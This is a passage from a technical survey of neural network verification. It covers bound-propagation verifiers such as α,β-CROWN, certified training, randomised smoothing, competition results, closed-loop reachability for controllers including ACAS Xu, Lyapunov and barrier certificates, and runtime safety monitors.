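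AI2, a verifier that Gehr and colleagues presented in 2018, applied this to neural networks. Besides boxes, it could use zonotopes, which describe each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Sharing the unknowns lets them cancel, as $x_2$ did above. For the two-unit network, a standard zonotope gives a range of −1 to 3. Its upper limit matches the linear bound, but its lower limit is worse than the 0 that interval arithmetic gives. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, keeps two linear expressions for every unit, one that is never above the unit's value and one that is never below it.

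CROWN, a 2018 method by Zhang and colleagues, works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden units, then replaces each unit with a line that lies above the ReLU if the unit's weight is positive and below it if the weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the units of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of a linear expression over a box is easy to find because each input takes a value at one end of its range. The calculation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast.

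For the toy alarm, which is on when $y \ge 0.5$, interval arithmetic could prove local robustness around (0.5, 0) only for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.125. But both units are always active for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25, so working backwards gives exactly $y = 2x_1$. The minimum of $y$ is then $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is at least 0.5 for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25, so this proves robustness up to the true limit.

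For an unstable unit, any line $r \ge \alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. DeepPoly uses a rule of thumb to set each slope to either 0 or 1. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the bound on the output, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains. Each adjustment requires a full backward pass through the network, but the search can stop at any time because every setting of the slopes gives a sound bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this method to speed up branch and bound on graphics processors.

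The right slope can decide a proof. Take the claim that $y$ is never less than $x_1$ in the two-unit network, which is true. With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the lower bound on the difference is

$$y - x_1 \ge (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1)\,x_1 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x_2.$$

All four ways of choosing slopes of 0 or 1 give a minimum of −1, which is too low to prove the claim. Setting both slopes to 1/2 makes the right-hand side zero everywhere, which proves it without any splitting.

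### A barrier for triangles

Better slopes cannot recover all the information that the triangle relaxation loses. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) brought the linear-relaxation verifiers they knew of into one framework. They computed the best bounds that any method in the framework could give for ReLU networks, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. Their results suggest an inherent barrier to tight verification for this class of methods.

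The two-unit network is a small example of the barrier. At (1, 0), the triangles allow each unit an output of 1.5, although the real outputs are 1. So no method that relies only on these two triangles can prove a bound below 3.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation that still treats units one at a time. The triangle relates a unit's output only to the weighted sum $z$, whereas the tighter relaxation also uses the separate inputs to that sum. In the two-unit network, the first unit's output is at most $1 + x_2$ everywhere in the square, and the second's is at most $1 - x_2$. Adding the two gives $y \le 2$, the exact maximum, without a split. A unit with many inputs has an enormous number of such inequalities, so a verifier must select the useful ones. In the paper's experiments, even a fast algorithm using the tighter relaxation did better than the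 strongest possible method limited to triangles.

The leading verifiers mostly get past the barrier by splitting, which replaces a triangle with two exact lines.

### Bounding thousands of cases at once

Each split adds a constraint. If the verifier assumes that the first unit of the two-unit network is on, then $x_1 + x_2$ must be at least 0. Plain bound propagation replaces the unit with $x_1 + x_2$ but still minimizes or maximizes over the whole square, including points that violate this constraint. With both units on, $y$ equals $2x_1$, and its minimum over the square is −2. But the two constraints together prevent $x_1$ from being negative, so the true minimum is 0.

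Earlier verifiers dealt with such constraints by solving a linear programme for every case. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the constraints into the bound instead. For any $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ that are zero or more,

$$y \ge 2x_1 - \beta_1 (x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2 (x_1 - x_2)$$

holds whenever both units are on, because the bound only subtracts quantities that are not negative there. With both multipliers at 1, the right-hand side is exactly 0, the true minimum. β-CROWN finds good multipliers by gradient descent, just as α-CROWN finds slopes. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times as fast as with linear programmes. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases in parallel this way.

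The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, won the 2021 verification competition. On a typical problem it first searches for a counterexample, then tries a proof without splitting, and only then starts branch and bound.

A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the two-unit network's input square into quarters, the linear bounds are 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1, just enough to prove that $y$ is at most 2.5. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that this works because the linear bounds are often tight enough once the pieces are tiny. Halving every input's range produces $2^n$ pieces for $n$ inputs, so the method suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. It is impractical for images with thousands of pixels, where splitting on units works better.

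GenBaB extends α,β-CROWN to functions that have no "on" and "off" side to choose between, such as the sigmoid, the sine or the product of two variables. It cuts a function's input range at a chosen point and encloses each part between its own lines. More cuts shrink the gap between the lines and the function but never close it, because each part is still curved. The method matters for transformers, the architecture behind language models, and for networks that include the power flow equations.

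The order of the splits can matter as much as the bounds. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that most rules choose the next unit quickly from local information. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN shortlists units, tests a split on each, and picks the one that helps most. Davis and colleagues test two successive splits, but only for the first few decisions, where a bad choice does the most harm. In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, their scoring gives higher scores to splits that help both branches. A split that makes five other units stable in each branch scores 2.3, while one that makes nine stable in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8.

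In Marabou, this raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark, which is the paper's headline 57% gain. On several sets of digit classifiers, the number solved rose or fell by only a few. Looking ahead also takes time, so it helps only on hard problems. One easy problem went from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, and one hard problem went from 538 to 66 seconds. In α,β-CROWN, proofs that needed branch and bound took about 15% to 24% less time, but the tool solved only two more problems across six networks. This gain is useful but far smaller than the one from β-CROWN.

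### Training with the bounds in the loss

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. Robust training tries to reduce the worst loss anywhere in a small region around each training example. Computing this exactly would be too slow, so robust training uses an estimate, and Tjeng and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack can find, which may be too low. Certified training uses an upper bound from a verification method, which may be too high but is never too low.

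Certified training often uses interval arithmetic because it takes little compute. Its bounds are loose on an ordinary network, but training can push the weights towards values for which they are tight. This reduces accuracy, because the network also has to satisfy bounds that overestimate how much its output can change.

Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes the two kinds of loss, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, where each colour value may change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that the network's classification was both correct and locally robust for 66.0% of the test images. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

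A network's proved share can understate its robustness because the verifier may run out of time. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but had a lower proved share, at 60.3%. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. The true robust share is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one, so either could be more robust.

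### Certificates that hold with high probability

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty in exchange for scale. Instead of analysing the network's layers, it runs the network on many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, then no change smaller than

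$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58.

The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network. Instead, a program estimates a lower bound for $p$ from samples. With some small probability, such as one in a thousand, that bound is too high, and the certificate can then be wrong. A sound verifier can issue a wrong certificate only because of bugs or rounding errors.

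The certificate applies to the network combined with the noise, not to the network alone, so the system in service has to run the network many times for each decision. $R$ is a straight-line distance rather than a limit on each input. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, a distance of 0.58 covers an equal change to every value only if that change is below about 0.0015, or 0.4 of a brightness step. Smoothing works on networks of almost any size and design, but the basic method certifies only a classifier's decision near one input, so it cannot prove a statement such as "$y$ is at most 2.5 everywhere in the square".

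### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, compares these methods on the same problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered the 2025 edition and one withdrew, leaving seven ranked tools. The main ranking used the 16 benchmarks that at least half the participants had voted for, and another nine formed an extended track. Each team chose one of several equally priced types of rented machine and fixed its tool's settings before the organisers published the final problems. The organisers then ran all the tools. The time limits for the problems in each benchmark could total at most six hours. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080.

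The 2026 edition had 24 benchmarks in the main ranking and 13 ranked tools, according to Ladner and colleagues. The table shows the seven tools from 2025 and the newcomer that came second in 2026.

| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | Solved, of 2,699 | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | Solved, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
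| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |

A problem counts as solved if a tool finds either a proof or a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in 2025, 1,493 of them by proof. Some results reported as "proved" are not strict proofs. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and SobolBox infers its answers from samples, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. Some tools also gave wrong answers.

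α,β-CROWN's overall share fell slightly, from 95% to 94%, because the 2026 ranking included harder benchmarks that had been in the extended track. On the same benchmark the tools mostly improved or held steady. For two networks that sort photographs into 100 classes, α,β-CROWN went from 129 to 160 solved problems out of 200, and NeuralSAT from 112 to 137. PyRAT, which switched to a machine with a graphics processor, went from 40 to 163 out of 194 on networks for computer systems such as databases.

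Two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, which did most of the work. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, MILP and adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. The organisers did not penalise any of Vibecheck's answers in the main ranking.

Another 2026 entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits a problem into smaller ones. It solved 1,551 problems, nearly half of the total, but two thirds of these were solved by finding counterexamples. On the ACAS Xu networks, it proved 54 properties, while the best tools proved 139.

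### What parameter counts hide

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about the largest network in the 2025 competition. This does not mean that verification works for networks of that size in general. How hard a proof is also depends on how many inputs vary, how far they vary, and which functions the network contains. The following benchmarks come from the 2025 edition:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
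|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | box around variants of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | wide ranges of speed, distance and angle | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | $\varepsilon = 1/255$ | 125 of 200 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | camera moves of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 99 of 100 |
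| Artificial lattice networks (TLL) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | whole square from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one pixel value and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The sentence classifiers account for 40% of the problems in the 2025 main ranking, although each has only about 4,000 parameters. The lattice networks are much larger, with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero. The camera in the object-recognition benchmark moves by about a tenth of the width of a human hair, so proofs on that benchmark cover only movements too small for a person to notice.

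The vision transformers were the hardest in this table, although they are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. They contain products and exponentials as well as ReLUs, and the region lets every colour value change by one brightness step. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had also removed the images that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. The solved share of 62.5% therefore applies only to the hard cases that remained.

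In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of the 200 transformer problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result is hard to assess. The problem set excluded nearly all images with a known adversarial example, so hardly any counterexamples could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

A tool can also solve a high share of problems without proving robustness in any of them, because finding a counterexample counts as solving the problem. On a benchmark of 45 traffic-sign problems, α,β-CROWN solved 43 in 2025 and 36 in 2026, all by finding counterexamples. No tool in either year proved any of these networks robust around even one image.

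## 2018 to 2026: proofs about neural networks that control a physical system

A controller acts repeatedly on a physical system, called the plant, and each action changes what the controller must respond to next. Engineers call the two together a closed loop. The verifiers described so far check what a network does with one input at a time, which is not enough to show that the plant stays safe.

Take a heated tank whose temperature is $x$ degrees above its set point. Once a minute a controller changes the temperature by $u$, so the next deviation is $x + u$. Suppose the controller is a small network with two ReLUs:

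$$u = -\tfrac{5}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac{5}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

This controller always cools a tank that is too warm and heats one that is too cold, and a verifier could prove this for every $x$. But the controller overshoots. A deviation of 1 degree becomes −1.5 after one minute, 2.25 after two and about −3.4 after three. If the tank must stay within 2 degrees of its set point, it exceeds the limit after two minutes. With 1/2 in place of 5/2, the controller still has the same property, but the deviation halves every minute.

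The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks have the same weakness. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call them "sanity checks". A network should pass them, but passing does not guarantee that two aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter.

### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the plant could be in at each moment. It works in a cycle:

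1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Use a verifier's bounds to enclose every output the controller could give for those states.
3. Use the plant's equations to enclose every state that could come next.
4. Take that enclosure as the new starting set and repeat.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the analysis covers. If one does, the system may be unsafe, or the set may include unsafe states that the system can't reach.

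The physical system also keeps moving between the controller's decisions, so two cars can collide between one decision and the next. Tools therefore enclose the whole path between decisions, often with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers its error. Verisig, an early tool for sigmoid networks, rewrote the network as a hybrid system, a model that mixes continuous motion with discrete switches, so that an existing program for such systems could analyze the controller and the physical system together.

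The main difficulty is that each enclosure carries over the overestimate in the one before. For the gentler tank controller, with 1/2 in place of 5/2, and a starting deviation between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic finds that $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is exactly right. Adding the two intervals gives a next deviation between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because the sum pairs the warmest tank with the strongest heating, and this controller never heats a warm tank. The next step starts from that range and widens it further.

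Linear bounds keep some of the connection between $x$ and $u$. For deviations between $-r$ and $r$, they show that $u$ is within $r/4$ of $-x/2$, so the next deviation is at most $3r/4$.

| Minutes | Largest real deviation | From linear bounds | From interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 57.7 |

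After two minutes, interval arithmetic can no longer rule out a breach of the 2-degree limit, even though the real deviation is at most a quarter of a degree. The linear bounds also overestimate the deviation, but in this example they shrink fast enough to prove that the tank is safe.

Splitting the starting set at zero would remove the remaining slack from the linear bounds, because each ReLU would then be either on or off throughout each part. Most tools split this way when they cannot complete a proof. However, the number of parts grows quickly, and halving the range of each of twelve state variables produces 4,096 separate analyses.

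### Closing the loop on collision avoidance

Julian and Kochenderfer applied reachability analysis to two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. Verifiers such as Reluplex bounded the advice the networks could give, and a second program worked out every way an encounter could then develop. The analysis assumed only that turn rates and accelerations stay within set bounds, and it could also allow for slow pilot responses and inaccurate sensors. It showed that both systems were safe under the initial bounds. Julian and Kochenderfer then loosened the bounds until the analysis could no longer rule out a collision.

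The networks for climbs and descents differed from the lookup table they replaced in about 5% of cases. This does not prevent such a proof, because the proof concerns collisions, not agreement with the table. A more serious limitation is that the analysis of turns assumed fixed speeds for the two aircraft, 200 and 185 feet per second.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, rechecked the 45 networks that Reluplex had checked, this time letting both aircraft's speeds vary over their full range. They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation. For each small group of collision states, the program computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, runs the networks there, and keeps only the positions from which the networks would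 have given the advice that leads to the collision. It then repeats this step, one second further back each time. If no positions are left, that group of collision states can't be reached. If the program reaches a position where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the networks' range, it has found a valid encounter that ends in a collision.

This is practical because the analysed system rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the networks, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Each group of states then corresponds to a handful of distinct inputs, so the program can run the networks on all of them and needs no verifier. The method works for a network of any size or type, but the proof holds only for a system that rounds its inputs. This limit does not apply to the collisions, because Bak and Tran replayed each one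 on the original networks without rounding.

The analysis assumed perfect sensors, advice followed instantly and exactly, and an intruder that only flies straight, all of which favoured the networks. The program still found real collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second. The slower aircraft has already moved clear of the intruder's path and would have avoided a collision without the networks' advice, but they advise a turn that takes it back into the path. About a minute later the two aircraft are some 250 feet apart. In another encounter, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder crosses directly behind and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider that jump the probable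 cause.

They proved that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another real collision.

Random simulation would have given a misleading picture of which encounters are dangerous. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude, in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in earlier evaluation of the system. Each batch contained about 17 collisions. The intruder flew at least 928 feet per second in all of them, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. For aircraft that start at different altitudes, another 150 million simulations produced only about seven collisions.

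This result should not count heavily against any operational version of ACAS Xu. Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer had described these networks as prototypes trained on an early version of the logic table, and the title of Bak and Tran's paper also refers to an early prototype. Developers also judge collision avoidance systems by how far they reduce collisions over many simulated encounters, and a system can do well on that measure while causing a few new collisions. The result is a bigger problem for verification, because these networks can still steer an aircraft into another one even though Reluplex had proved most of the ten properties for them.

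Nobody has since proved the unrounded system safe over a comparable range, and no such proof is possible because the system allows collisions. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned the problem into a series of increasingly difficult benchmarks because they thought the full version was beyond the tools of the time. In a million random encounters at equal altitude, they saw collisions in 0.0008% of cases when the intruder flew straight. When it held a constant turn, the rate rose to between 0.04% and 0.06%, at least 50 times the rate under the earlier assumption of straight flight.

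### Four tools and twelve controllers

An annual competition, now in its eighth edition, compares tools for closed-loop verification on shared problems without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN, combining its linear bounds with a Taylor model of the plant.

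| Benchmark | State variables | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | angle stays in range | proved by three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | no near-collision in 10 steps | proved for slow initial descents, violated for fast ones |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | stay in a box, or reach a target | proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | reach a target within 10 s | proved by three tools |
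| Double pendulum | 4 | angles and rates stay in range | one controller proved; another, held to tighter limits, violated |
| Robot navigation | 4 | avoid an obstacle, reach a goal | proved for both controllers |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | settle within 8 s and stay there | proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | respect a speed limit for 40 s | proved only for a smaller starting set |
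| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | keep a safe distance for 5 s | proved by all four tools |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | reach a set altitude and hold it | proved by two tools |
| Airplane | 12 | position and angles stay in range | violated |

The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are much smaller than the largest networks in the open-loop competition, but two of the benchmarks remain unsolved as stated.

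The number of state variables does not explain which benchmarks are hard to verify. The pole on a cart has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis has to pass through the network 500 times. No other benchmark needs more than 50 passes. CORA could prove the requirement only after it shrank the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. In the docking problem, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its reachable set grew too large to prove the requirement, much as interval arithmetic's bounds do on the tank. JuliaReach proved the requirement for half the range of initial speeds.

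CORA completed its proof for the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

Training made more difference than any of this on the navigation benchmark, which has two controllers of the same design. The developers trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error) and the other on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the robustly trained one in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could not verify the ordinary controller.

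Some of the proofs also cover fewer cases than the table suggests. In the vertical collision avoidance problem, a pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations. The three tools that entered replaced this choice with a fixed rule, such as always taking the middle value, and the intruder's relative altitude at the start varied by only four feet. With the middle value, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second. When they always used the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, they proved safety only for 19.5 feet per second.

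Whether a network meets a requirement can depend on how the verification tool models timing. In the standard version of the single pendulum, the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between, and three tools proved the requirement. immrax assumes that the controller responds continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the requirement. The previous year's report, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), had noted the same disagreement.

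The tools improved little between the two editions. The benchmarks were identical, NNV dropped out, and the four returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same instances as before, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

### Proofs without a time limit

A reachability proof usually covers only a fixed number of steps. Five seconds may be enough for a cruise controller reacting to one braking manoeuvre, but a cooling system has to run for years. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates, which are older tools from control theory, handle long-running systems by replacing the step-by-step calculation with a condition on a single step.

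Write $x^+$ for the state that follows $x$ when the controller is in the loop. A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns a number to each state, something like a height above a target state $x^*$ at which the system can rest. Within a region where $V(x) \le c$, it must satisfy

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x^+) < V(x) \ \text{ for all } x \ne x^*.$$

The value of $V$ falls at every step, so the state can never leave the region. If the region is closed and bounded, and $V$ and the dynamics are continuous, the state also approaches the target.

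A barrier certificate $B$ proves less and asks for less. It draws a line between the starting states and the unsafe ones that the system never crosses:

$$B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every initial } x, \qquad B(x) > 0 \ \text{ for every unsafe } x,$$
$$\text{if } B(x) \le 0, \ \text{ then } B(x^+) \le 0.$$

These versions apply to systems that move in steps. For systems that move continuously, conditions on the rate of change of $V$ and $B$ replace the comparison between $x$ and $x^+$.

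For the gentler tank controller, $V(x) = |x|$ is a Lyapunov function, because the deviation halves every minute. If the tank starts within 1 degree of its set point and must stay within 2, then $B(x) = |x| - 1$ is a barrier certificate. If a draught can also shift the temperature by up to 0.2 degrees a minute, the Lyapunov condition fails, because the draught can push a tank away from its set point. The barrier certificate still holds, because a deviation of at most 1 degree becomes at most 0.7 degrees after a minute.

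*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European particle physics laboratory, gives a practical example of the two kinds of requirement. A temperature should settle around 30 °C and must never exceed 60 °C. A Lyapunov function can prove that the temperature settles, and a barrier certificate can prove that it stays within the limit.

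Each condition involves only one step, so an ordinary neural network verifier can check it, and errors cannot build up over a chain of enclosures. Finding $V$ or $B$ is difficult. Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the function and then try to verify it. If the verifier finds a counterexample, that candidate has failed, but the system may still be stable and another candidate may work. According to Fink and colleagues, constructing valid certificates for large nonlinear networks is still an open problem.

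Kaulen and colleagues list two sets of control certificates among the benchmarks in the 2025 open-loop competition. The networks in cersyve have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. LSNC-ReLU has 275 parameters and six inputs, and concerns a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Verifiers must check the Lyapunov condition on rings of the form $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, which exclude the target because $V$ cannot decrease there. The α,β-CROWN team also replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers would not have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof therefore covers the approximation, and someone would have to bound its error before the proof could apply to a quadrotor.

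Verifiers are getting faster at such problems. A new technique in α,β-CROWN discards parts of the region that are already settled. On Lyapunov functions, it cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides the work differently, into a proof about the physics and a proof about the network. The first uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Earlier researchers had used it to prove the safety of an envelope for collision avoidance, a rule that lists the safe actions in each situation. The second proof must show that the network always picks an action inside the envelope. Because the envelope is derived from the physics, it is enough to check each evaluation of the network separately.

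The paper argues that this can be more efficient than following the plant step by step, because the analysis of the network no longer has to include the dynamics. The method also covers states from which safe control is possible but which step-by-step methods tend to rule out because of approximation errors. However, someone has to supply the envelope, and a cautious envelope will reject some safe networks.

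### Internet traffic and particle accelerators

Published proofs for infrastructure outside the power grid are much more modest than those for aircraft. One example is congestion control, which sets how fast a computer sends data to avoid overloading the links along the way. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu et al., 2021) studied neural networks trained by reinforcement learning for this task, for video streaming and for scheduling jobs in computing clusters. Its platform, whiRL, combines a neural network verifier with model checking, which searches sequences of steps for one that breaks a requirement. It proved that the networks meet some natural requirements and found scenarios in which they violate others. Because there are no exact equations for other users' traffic, a proof about congestion control rests on assumptions about which observations can follow one another.

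At CERN, engineers have trained a neural network to imitate a cooling tower's existing controller, which chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem. Fink and colleagues describe how an earlier team there verified selected properties of the network. One property was that the fan can reach a certain range of speeds. To check this, the verifier tries to prove that the fan speed is outside the range for every input. If it succeeds, the requirement fails. A counterexample is an input that brings the fan into the range, which shows that the requirement holds.

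These statements are all about the network alone. Checking them would reveal a controller that can never run the fan at full speed, but it does not show that the water stays cool. CERN's other work is at an earlier stage. Researchers there have taken first steps towards verifying a network that estimates parameters for radiation monitors, and are studying the robustness of one that helps align the crystal collimators of the Large Hadron Collider.

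Much of the effort goes into deciding what to prove. Fink and colleagues describe how a safety engineer states a requirement, a control engineer turns it into limits on the plant, and a formal methods specialist translates those limits into input for a verification tool. They often have to repeat these steps several times, partly because the three use different vocabularies.

### Guarding the network instead of proving it

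If a network is too large or its behaviour too irregular to verify, engineers can add a runtime monitor that checks each action before it takes effect. If the action could lead to danger, the monitor passes control to a simple backup controller that engineers have already proved safe.

For the tank, the monitor could compute $x + u$ and accept the network's action only if the result lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise it applies the backup, $u = -x/2$. A tank that starts within 1 degree of its set point then never leaves that range, whatever the network does. The proof covers the monitor, the backup and the plant, so it still holds if the network has a billion parameters or changes every week.

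The first difficulty with a monitor is that its backup must be able to keep the plant safe from every state in which it might have to take over. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range and the two still collided, so a monitor with the same range and the same available turns could also have been too late. A monitor must also allow for uncertainty. If a draught can change the temperature by up to 0.2 degrees, the monitor can accept only actions that bring the predicted deviation within 0.8 degrees, so it will reject some that would have been safe. Frequent interventions reduce the benefit of having the network. The monitor also needs its own computing time and reliable sensors, and its guarantee depends on an accurate model of the plant.

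*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant for collision avoidance that corrects the network without a backup controller. The method runs the network on every entry of the original lookup table and stores the entries it gets wrong in a smaller table. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. A less accurate network is acceptable, but it needs a larger table of exceptions. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each and reproduced at least 97% of the entries. With their tables of exceptions, they took up almost a thousand times less space than the full table for turns and more than ten times less for climbs and descents.

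The combined system always agrees with the original table at the table's grid points, but not necessarily between them. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu covered the space between grid points. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box, but only for one pair of speeds and with no time left before loss of vertical separation. The full specifications of ACAS X are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified tables that Christensen and colleagues compressed. Finally, the approach needs a complete table of correct answers. The designers of ACAS X computed one before anyone trained a network, but a controller that learned by trial and error has nothing comparable to check against.

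## 2019 to 2026: networks that judge whether a power grid is secure

There is no complete table of which power grid operating points are secure, but engineers can calculate whether any given point is. The calculation is slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it and use verification to find where the approximation can be wrong.

### What a grid has to survive

Security assessment tests whether a grid would stay within its limits if part of it failed. The usual criterion is N-1 security, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component on a list. Most studies list only lines, but the definition in *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening* (2025) also covers generators and transformers.

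When a line fails, its power immediately moves to other lines and may overload them. To check for this, engineers remove the line from a model of the grid and solve the power flow equations, which give the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. The full AC power flow equations are non-linear. DC power flow is a linear approximation that ignores losses and reactive power (power that moves back and forth without doing work) and treats voltage levels as fixed.

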